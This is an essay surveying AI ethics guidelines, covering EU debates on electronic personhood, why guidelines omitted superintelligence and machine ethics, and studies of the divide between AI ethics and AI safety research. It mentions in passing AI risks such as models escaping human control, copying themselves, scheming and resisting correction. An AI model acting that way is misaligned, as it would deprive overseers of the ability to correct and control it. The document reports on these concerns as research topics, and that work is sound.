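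Suppose a care robot with this status gives a patient the wrong dose, and a court awards her €50,000. If the robot's fund, which the clinic pays into, holds €10,000, she loses the other €40,000 unless the law also lets her pursue the clinic or the manufacturer. Compulsory insurance, which was also on the Parliament's list, was a simpler solution. She would collect the full sum without proving who was at fault, and the robot would not need to be treated as a person.

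In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in law, robotics and AI made the case against electronic persons in an open letter to the Commission. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, was the main organiser. She had already advised the Parliament's legal affairs committee against the idea in a 2016 study. The signatories argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and that none of the available legal models fitted:

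- If robots were persons as humans are, they would have human rights, such as dignity and fair pay.
- If they were persons as companies are, there would have to be humans behind them who direct them and represent them.
- If they resembled a trust, a human trustee would still be responsible in the last resort.

The second and third points are good arguments against making a robot the only liable party. They are weaker against a status that leaves the humans liable too, but such a status adds little. Bryson and two lawyers had reached a similar conclusion in 2017.

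The Parliament was not otherwise sympathetic to artificial moral agents. The same resolution treated Asimov's laws as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Boden, Bryson and their colleagues had said much the same in Britain in 2010.

Parliament cut back the resolution's discussion of superintelligence, much as the expert group did in its guidelines. A recital in Delvaux's 2016 draft warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that without preparation people might lose control of their own creation and even risk the survival of the species. The version that Parliament adopted mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

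### Responsibility stays with people

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's standing ethics advisers, argued in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) that people cannot shift moral responsibility to machines. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it thought that only human beings are autonomous in the ethical sense, since no machine, however sophisticated, can set its own norms and live by them. This position is stricter than that of Floridi, who held that a machine could be accountable without being responsible.

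Smuha recalled that a representative presented the ethics advisers' statement at the expert group's first meeting in June 2018, as the first theoretical input to the drafting. The draft's footnote on moral agents expresses the same worry about responsibility. But the advisers held that a machine cannot be a moral agent, while the expert group accepted in its draft that one might be built and warned against doing so.

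In its 2017 report on robotics ethics, UNESCO's advisory commission COMEST tried to divide responsibility according to how a robot makes its decisions. It held the maker responsible for a deterministic robot, which follows fixed rules and so behaves predictably. For a cognitive robot, which learns and is harder to predict, it preferred to share responsibility among the designer, manufacturer, seller and user. A timed pill dispenser and a robot that learns when to remind patients to take their pills would therefore come under different rules, even if they harmed a patient in the same way. The commission also thought it counterintuitive to call robots persons as long as they lack qualities such as free will, self-consciousness and moral agency.

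By 2019 electronic personhood had few defenders in official bodies. That June, the Commission's expert group recommended that lawmakers not give AI systems legal personality, calling the idea inconsistent with human responsibility and a serious moral hazard. Van Wynsberghe, a member of the group, and Bryson had argued for similar conclusions, but the public record does not show who wrote the passage. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and declared legal personality for AI unnecessary.

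### What became of each decision

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is not binding, but it is clearer about personhood than the 2017 report. It says that people or organisations must always bear the ultimate responsibility, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not ban electronic persons and has no need to, because all its duties fall on the people and organisations that supply or use AI.

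| Concern | EU draft, 2018 | EU guidelines, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Footnote on self-improving AGI | Named in a footnote, with the disagreement | Not named | Not named; a recital covers loss of control over powerful models |
| Artificial moral agents | Footnote: a threat to human responsibility | Named in the same footnote | Responsibility stays with people; no legal personality | Duties fall on suppliers and users |
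| Artificial consciousness | Footnote on suffering and rights | Named in the same footnote | Nothing on machines that suffer | Nothing |
| Citizen scoring | Critical concern | Critical concern | States should not use AI for it | Several forms banned |
| Autonomous weapons | Critical concern | Critical concern | People should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI | Military AI excluded |

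Metzinger had written in 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw red lines. That Commission disappointed him at first. He and Coeckelbergh criticised its White Paper on AI in a 2020 newspaper article, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, and the English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, accuses the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. But the Commission proposed the AI Act a year later, and three of the four red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn, all but the one on weapons, have some counterpart in it. Besides its bans on scoring, the law restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions, and requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine.

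The recital on powerful models covers some of what the expert group had cut. It mentions control problems that arise when a model is not aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This is close to the draft's footnote on self-improving AGI, but there is little reason to think it came from there. The Commission's 2021 proposal had nothing similar. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as chatbots were spreading.

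The Act will also require makers to design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, which the nurse with the care robot could use.

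## Why did most guidelines leave both concerns out?

Some members of the European expert group explained publicly why they had argued about longer-term concerns, but most drafters never explained their omissions. Researchers have had to infer the reasons from the texts and from who wrote them. Even Schiff and colleagues, who scored AGI as a separate topic, wrote that they could not definitively show why drafters gave it so little attention. Some of the gaps also result from how researchers chose their samples rather than from anything drafters did.

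Researchers and critics have offered at least five explanations. Nearly all of them are about superintelligence, and some fit machine ethics badly.

### Did computer scientists think AGI was absurd?

Hagendorff suggested that AGI was missing because computer scientists, rather than philosophers, wrote most of the guidelines. He thought people without technical experience, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, expressed fear of superintelligence more often, while "real" experts generally regarded strong AI (roughly, AGI) as "rather absurd".

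His source was *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), an essay by Ryan Calo, a technology law specialist at the University of Washington. An Irish Times article, *sorry elon musk machines will not win* (2017), includes the passage. Calo wrote that nothing in the literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even "a lower mammal". He thought this explained why predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. The passage gives his impression of who was worried and includes no survey of computer scientists.

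The guidelines don't fit Hagendorff's suggestion well. At least six of his 22 documents discuss AGI or superintelligence, and AI researchers or engineers had a large part in four of those six: the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter, the Beijing principles and the IEEE's 2016 draft. The computer scientists Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld both signed the Asilomar principles. Four of the documents in which Hagendorff found nothing on AGI came from AI Now, whose staff study the social effects of AI.

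The Asilomar signatures are also limited evidence, because the organisers chose whom to invite and Weld signed with misgivings. The signatures show that respected computer scientists took the subject seriously, but not how many did.

A computer scientist could also leave out AGI without finding it absurd. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a 2016 exchange in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom, using survey data to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

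Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He asked how anyone could work on that problem productively when nobody had set foot there. A drafter who agreed with Ng would have had nothing useful to write about AGI, however likely she thought it was. This explanation is more plausible than Hagendorff's, because it doesn't require most experts to have rejected the idea of AGI altogether.

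### A preference for problems with technical fixes

Hagendorff also noticed that engineers had found technical fixes, or could hope to find them, for accountability, privacy and fairness, the topics covered most often in the guidelines he reviewed. Several companies had released software for detecting and reducing bias, and researchers had ways of learning from personal data while hiding any one person's record. Nobody had anything comparable for superintelligence. The Berkeley group's work on off switches analyzed a simplified model and did not produce software that companies could install.

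The availability of technical fixes explains some of the pattern, but the guidelines also covered problems that no software fixes. Of the 22 guidelines, 16 covered the common good, sustainability or well-being, 11 covered solidarity or inclusion, and nine covered the future of employment. Public complaints about bias may also have come first, giving companies a reason to build tools against it.

Schiff and colleagues found the preference for fixable problems mainly in company documents, which emphasised bias and transparency. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth. Campaign groups, universities and professional bodies covered a wider range of topics than companies or governments did.

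Hagendorff also linked the preference to gender. He drew on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who contrasted a calculating ethics of justice, which she found more typical of men, with an ethics of care that attends to relationships. Women made up 41.7% of the guidelines' named authors, or 31.3% without AI Now's reports. Even if this explains why drafters wrote so much about fairness, it doesn't explain why they left out superintelligence. Hagendorff thought AI Now's reports came closest to an ethics of care, and by his own count they left out AGI too.

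### Whom the guidelines were for

A simpler explanation is that guidelines were instructions to companies about the systems they already used. A clinic that buys a care robot has to decide who receives the robot's e-mails and what happens when the robot breaks down, but the clinic has no decision to make about superintelligence.

Jobin's team recorded the intended audience of each of their 84 documents:

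| Intended audience | Documents |
|---|---|
| Several groups at once | 27 |
| The issuer's own members, staff or field | 24 |
| Public sector | 10 |
| Private sector | 5 |
| Developers or designers | 3 |
| "Organisations" | 1 |
| Researchers | 1 |
| Not specified | 13 |

These figures from Jobin and colleagues don't support the idea that most guidelines were instructions to companies. Only five were for the private sector. The total rises to 34, or 40%, if we add those for developers, designers, researchers and organisations, and every document that issuers wrote for their own people. Even that is too high, because the 24 self-directed documents include some for members of a learned society. Another 37 were for the public sector or for several groups at once. Governments and funders could have acted on a request for research into long-term risk, as the drafters in Beijing evidently hoped.

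What the issuer makes may matter more than who the readers are. OpenAI's charter binds only OpenAI, and it is almost entirely about AGI because OpenAI intended to build it. SAP, which sells business software, seems to have left AGI out. Schiff's team similarly suggested that organisations differ in what they consider themselves responsible for. Companies think of customers, governments of the national economy, and campaign groups of holding companies and governments to account. On this view, most documents left AGI out because few issuers thought dealing with it was their job.

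### What the issuers stood to gain

Critics suspected that companies chose topics that would not lead to regulation. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) studied seven public statements on ethical AI, including those of the Partnership on AI, OpenAI, the Montréal group and Axon, a company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. The paper used frame analysis, a method of studying which problems and solutions writers treat as obvious and which they leave out.

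"Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer" (2019) found that the writers of AI ethics statements scrutinised design decisions but never gave business decisions the same scrutiny. They treated every problem as a reason for "better building", and no statement offered not building as an alternative. The closest was the Toronto Declaration, drafted by human rights groups, which said companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination was too high. Axon's chief executive said its ethics board could not veto the company's plans.

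A company would have good reason to like this way of discussing ethics, since it turns criticism into product improvement. This may help explain why few guidelines contain bans. Hagendorff had suggested discussing AGI as research that people might want to prohibit. "Better building" rules out that discussion but not AGI itself, since OpenAI was one of the seven. Greene and colleagues cited its charter as an example of treating advanced AI as inevitable and leaving the choices to experts. Even OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival commits it to helping that rival build AGI.

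Fear of regulation also seems a poor explanation for why companies avoided superintelligence. Discrimination was already illegal in many countries, while no law covered superintelligence. A company that wanted to keep lawmakers away from its products would have done better to write about distant dangers than about bias, but companies gave bias and transparency high priority. They may have preferred topics on which they could plausibly claim to regulate themselves. That would explain how they wrote about bias, but it would explain much less about why they left out AGI.

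Motives are hard to establish in any case. In their 2020 overview, Schiff and colleagues described six that an issuer might have:

- It wants to benefit society.
- It wants an economic or political advantage.
- It is planning changes within its own organisation.
- It wants to influence others, for example by heading off regulation. In a short book on AI, Microsoft argued that regulation would work best if everyone first had "sufficient time" to identify the key principles.
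- It wants to look responsible, whether or not it is.
- It wants to look like a leader.

An issuer can have several of these at once, and the researchers said they had no systematic way to infer which ones applied.

Critics paid too little attention to the wish to look like a leader. India's strategists wrote that the country needed to "take the plunge" because the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China had already published plans. Mexico's were proud that their country was the first in Latin America to "join this elite club". People who want to join a group tend to write about the same topics as its members, so a topic that early drafters left out could stay out without anyone deciding against it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would apply to both machine ethics and superintelligence.

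Companies issued only 26 of the 112 documents in the 2021 study, while governments and international bodies issued 54. Even if every company had avoided AGI to escape regulation, it probably wouldn't have ended up near the bottom of the list unless many governments had left it out too. Governments had a different interest, economic growth, and Schiff's team found that they were often more open about wanting it than companies were. A warning about catastrophe would have been out of place in a plan to attract investment. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) still left for future research the question of whether differences between sectors reflect organisations' efforts to frame problems in their own interest.

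### Was superintelligence a distraction?

Some people thought it was right to leave superintelligence out. In a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who later helped to write all of AI Now's reports, complained that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She argued that engineers were building sexism and racism into systems that classify people, and that those systems might already be increasing inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

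In her closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford also wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She added that the threats had already arrived for people who already faced bias.

That October, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They had helped to organise the workshops behind the White House report published that week. Having co-written the article, Calo had already taken a side in the dispute when he wrote the essay that Hagendorff used as evidence of what experts thought.

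Crawford's complaint about money was reasonable when she made it in June 2016. Musk and the Leverhulme Trust had already put money into work that included long-term risk, while the donors behind the Ethics and Governance Fund did not announce it until seven months later. The claim that worry about superintelligence crowded out attention to present harms fits the guidelines much less well, because their drafters wrote about privacy and fairness more than almost anything else.

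There is good evidence that the argument influenced drafters in only a few cases. The clearest is AI Now's reports, the first of which had "in the Near-Term" in its title. Drafters who raised AGI and set it aside, like those of a 2018 Austrian government paper that Schiff's team cites, mostly did so because they thought the threat uncertain or unrealistic. That is a reason to postpone the subject, but Crawford made the stronger claim that discussing it did harm.

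### Are near-term and long-term concerns really separate?

Seth Baum, who had won a 2015 grant to study paths to superintelligence, replied to Crawford within months. Baum (2016) agreed that existing AI was nowhere near superintelligent and already caused problems, including bias and injuries from robots. He thought the problems of existing AI and of superintelligence were not fundamentally distinct. If they were, he wrote, it might be worth debating which deserved more attention. He proposed ways to address both at once, beginning with a change in the AI community's norms, which he thought overemphasized technology for its own sake. A laboratory that asked whether a system was worth building would be less likely to release a biased product or to rush towards a dangerous one.

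In 2018 he returned to the subject and argued for reconciling the two factions, which he called "presentists" and "futurists". In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also proposed to bridge near- and long-term concerns, writing of two "seemingly separate" communities. The care robot shows one way the concerns connect. If designers learn how to make it explain why it reported a patient, she can challenge the report, and engineers can use the same method to check the goals of a much more capable successor. The connection is weaker for measures that serve only one side, such as strict control of self-improving AI.

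Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were clear enough to help connect the two sets of concerns. They showed that writers often defined the two labels by different standards. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

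They separated four questions, each with a range of possible answers. For example, a team might study 20 hospital wards where care robots report refused pills, to find out whether patients will stop refusing treatment altogether after decades of such reporting.

- **Capabilities: how advanced is the AI?** It is not advanced at all. The robots are already on the wards.
- **Impacts: how far ahead are the effects?** They are far ahead. A habit of refusing could take a generation to disappear.
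- **Certainty: how well does anyone understand the problem?** The answer is mixed. The team can count refusals this year, but a forecast for 30 years ahead is speculative.
- **Extremity: how large could the effects be?** They are small on 20 wards and large if every hospital buys the robots.

The project involves near-term technology with long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" had led researchers to neglect such questions, including whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent. That question combines Crawford's subject with the long time horizon of the people she criticised.

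Answering the four questions does not settle what deserves funding. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that some researchers disagree about values, such as whether people alive today matter more than future people, or whether the worst off should come first. Crawford's closing lines read like an argument for putting the worst off first. If so, better forecasts of AGI might not have changed her mind.

### Do the explanations fit machine ethics?

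Most of these explanations fit machine ethics less well than superintelligence. The Andersons' robot is near-term on all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions. It used existing technology, its effects would be immediate, its designers understood the problem of a patient refusing a pill, and its scale was small. Drafters who left out only remote or speculative subjects would have had no reason to leave out machine ethics.

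Computer scientists could not have dismissed machine ethics as outsiders' fantasy either, because Michael Anderson, Conitzer and Rossi were computer scientists and Nao was a working robot. A preference for technical fixes should even have helped the subject, since giving a machine a moral principle is an attempt at one. But drafters who wanted a fix they could recommend immediately would have found only laboratory prototypes.

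The companies had reasons both for and against presenting their machines as moral agents. A manufacturer might like the public to blame the machine for a bad decision, as Bryson feared, but advertising that a product makes moral choices invites questions about who approved those choices. Sage and IBM, for example, took roughly opposite positions on machines as agents.

The guidelines' focus on present systems best explains the omission. Most software that companies used in 2018 gave a score or recommendation to a person who made the decision, so its makers could reasonably think that machine morality did not concern them. Where a machine had to act by itself, drafters could take up the question, as Germany's commission on automated driving did.

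Another reason applied to machine ethics but not really to superintelligence. Several drafters in Jobin's sample considered whether a machine should carry moral responsibility and decided that it should not. A drafter who held this view could conclude that guidelines were for people and didn't need to describe how a machine should reason, although the Andersons, who argued for machine ethics, also wanted responsibility to stay with humans.

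The Montréal drafters did raise a question of this kind. According to Greene and colleagues, they asked the public, among other things, whether autonomous agents should be able to run an abattoir or kill an animal. That is Danielson's question about which decisions to hand over at all. The drafters then wrote principles about designing AI to serve social goods, such as ending discrimination and protecting people from propaganda. Greene and colleagues also wrote that the drafters could assume readers would accept that developers should create "moral machines", but they used the phrase to mean machines that people design responsibly.

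## Did AI ethics and AI safety research merge?

By the 2020s people spoke of two research communities, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and rarely of machine ethics as a third. Researchers have measured how much safety researchers write papers with ethics researchers, respond to their arguments and publish in the same places. The results look more like separation than like the AI ethics wave absorbing the older worry about superintelligence. The main exception is the question of which values a machine should act on, which machine ethicists had worked on for years and both communities now study.

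### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if it matched only that field's keywords, and "mixed" (9.5%) if it matched both. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

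Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that connect two people in the same field. Suppose six researchers work on care robots. Ada, Ben and Cleo study off switches, a safety topic, and Dev, Eva and Finn study patients' privacy, an ethics topic. Ada, Ben and Cleo have all written papers with one another, which makes three collaborations. Dev has written with Eva, and Eva with Finn, which makes two more. Cleo has also written a paper with Dev. Five of the six collaborations are within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or about 83%.

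- Five of the six ties are within one field, so homophily is 83%.
- Of the four ties that involve a safety researcher, three are within safety (75%).
- Of the three ties that involve an ethics researcher, two are within ethics (67%).

The real figures are almost the same, at 83.1%, 73.5% and 68.2%. The two groups of authors were similar in size, so if people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, only about half of the ties would have been within one field.

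The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Suppose Cleo's paper with Dev makes her a "mixed" author, and the calculation leaves out mixed authors. Her three ties disappear and the other three are each within one field, so her work in both fields raises homophily to 100%. The three published percentages agree to the decimal place if every tie connects people labelled either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. Either choice matters a lot, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed.

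Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between authors, counted in steps through the network. In the example, Ada is four steps from Finn, through Cleo, Dev and Eva. In the real network, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Ethics authors were thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author, which suggests that they were only loosely connected to one another.

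Roytburg and Miller's weakest claim is that the link between the fields depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Most of the dependence arises because co-authorship networks generally include a few very prolific people, and little of it comes from the divide between the fields.

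### Do the papers discuss each other?

Researchers can influence each other without co-authoring papers, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what papers contain. It compared all 1,775 papers that AIES and the fairness conference FAccT had published since 2018 with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low.

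| Engages with the other field? | Combines the two? | Their name for it | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Low | High | Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics.

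The scores do not measure motive, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal. Someone studying biased loan decisions may have no reason to mention shutdown. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the improved figure is not an independent check. Even so, the scores could hide a merger only if the model had been wrong very often.

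### Where alignment research went

AIES was never the main venue for alignment research. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety had no conference of its own at the time, but its researchers regularly held workshops at large AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They also had institutions outside universities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied four of these: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time, all of which she could do without hearing of AIES.

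This independence has drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers shed "academia's baggage" and perhaps some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials, so that outsiders could challenge a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

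Later the work moved into the main programmes of the large conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), slightly more than the 1,213 ethics papers that year. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years appeared at the three ethics conferences, where they made up under 4% of all papers. That is close to the 5% of AIES papers in 2018 and 2019 whose titles were about long-term risk or value alignment. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but safety research seems to have grown elsewhere and never had much presence at the ethics conferences.

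Ethics researchers also published at the large conferences, where about two-thirds of their papers appeared. The two communities therefore often attended the same events, but they presented different work.

Only part of the superintelligence tradition made this move. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Another 37 were on the mathematical theory of agents, as Fallenstein and Taylor's work had been. A total of 28 were about scheming, keeping control of untrustworthy systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro did not count workshops, company reports or forum posts, where researchers publish much of the work on these subjects.

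Their own concern was racism. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. They admit that their definitions classify most research on bias as ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others, published as ethics research, found that safety methods (filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model) had harmed speakers of African American English.

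The answer looks different under a wider definition of safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the most common subject was systems that fail on noisy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that included existential risk and machines resisting correction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research is much broader than worry about extinction. That is true of their sample, but they found it by searching for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search would match many papers on making classifiers more reliable, whatever the researchers thought of Bostrom's arguments.

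### The years nobody measured

| Study | Papers | Period | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | 2020–2025 | Co-authorship |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | 2020–2025 | Subject, venue and vocabulary |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 3,555 | Ethics papers from 2018; search ended July 2025 | Engagement with the other field |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 | Search ended November 2023 | Risks and methods in safety research |

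These studies provide little evidence about the wave. Two start in 2020, the third starts in 2018, and the fourth covers only safety papers. Nobody has counted whether researchers from the two sides wrote together more often in 2016 than in 2022. The separation of the 2020s may have followed a period of real contact, or the two sides may never have had much contact. Shared grants and workshops, and joint papers such as the one by Winfield and Yampolskiy, show that particular people were in contact, but this is far short of a merger.

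The keywords are also a problem. Roytburg and Miller took them from recent surveys of each field, putting "corrigibility" on the safety list and "machine ethics" on the ethics list. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute had funded both under one heading. The same search on papers from that year would show a divide partly because the lists already separate the two topics.

### Where machine ethics went

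Machine ethics is harder to follow, and nobody seems to have traced it through the journals. Its researchers wrote about a fifth of the papers at the first two AIES conferences, and the IEEE's main journal devoted an issue to it in 2019. The later studies barely treat it as a separate field. Roytburg and Miller include it as one of 102 keywords, and Silva and Oduro have no category for it. Their closest categories are "normative and philosophical foundations", with 313 ethics papers, and "alignment training", with 398 safety papers. A paper on training a language model to weigh a patient's autonomy against her health could fall into either, depending on whether its abstract emphasizes the philosophy or the training.

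Some machine ethics work continued under a safety label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began part of their 2025 search from 11 influential safety papers, including *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a dataset for testing language models on moral judgments. The Andersons had also checked their program against accepted moral judgments.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) concluded that value alignment is where the two communities meet most directly. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with "normative and moral reasoning", compared with 10% of the disengaged ones, while none of the 59 bridging papers was about making systems robust against attack. The bridging papers typically applied a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn. The confrontational papers took up moral reasoning just as often, but some expressed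 doubt that anyone could combine values people disagree about into a single target.

Moral reasoning was a topic in 31% of the bridging papers and 10% of the disengaged papers, but that is only 18 bridging papers and roughly 330 disengaged ones. Most researchers who wrote about moral reasoning did not engage with the other community. Machine ethics came closer to being absorbed than superintelligence did, though only part of each community took up its question.

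### The disputes of 2023

The public quarrel began on 28 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute quoted its own Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and complained, Fortune (2023) reported, that companies were not doing so.

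Three days later Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, replied on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and pointed out that they had made them first. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions. Gebru also complained that the letter misinterpreted their paper, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

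In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly counted 26 confrontational papers from ethics and six from safety. However, Häggström leans towards safety, and people can dismiss a subject without asking anyone to drop it. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark said that once people are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton ranked the threat from superior machines above bias and discrimination,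 but added that bias was happening now and needed urgent attention. Silva and Oduro quote only the first half of his remark.

Whether attention to extinction took anything away from ethics is a question of fact, though Crawford had already assumed in 2016 that it did. Häggström describes two early attempts to test this. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethical problems. He considers neither conclusive. Silva and Oduro's counts partly fit this pattern. Ethics kept a steady 5–7% of all papers while safety grew, but the share of ethics papers at the large technical conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

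### Working together under the name of safety

In an AIES paper about the dispute, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas called the two sides "overlapping communities". Some of this overlap is visible in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its authors include Deborah Raji, whose study of biased AI products won a prize at AIES in 2019, as well as Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles. Its outside reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and AJung Moon, who had co-chaired the IEEE's committee on building norms into machines, informally reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

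A list of reviewers doesn't show how much their comments changed the report. Roytburg and Miller complained that the 2025 report largely neglected bias and fairness. Silva and Oduro, who have less sympathy for safety research, note that the 2026 edition defines risk more broadly than AI companies do in their safety rules.

The most deliberate attempt to join the fields is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members, praising the association for bringing the two communities together but noting that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
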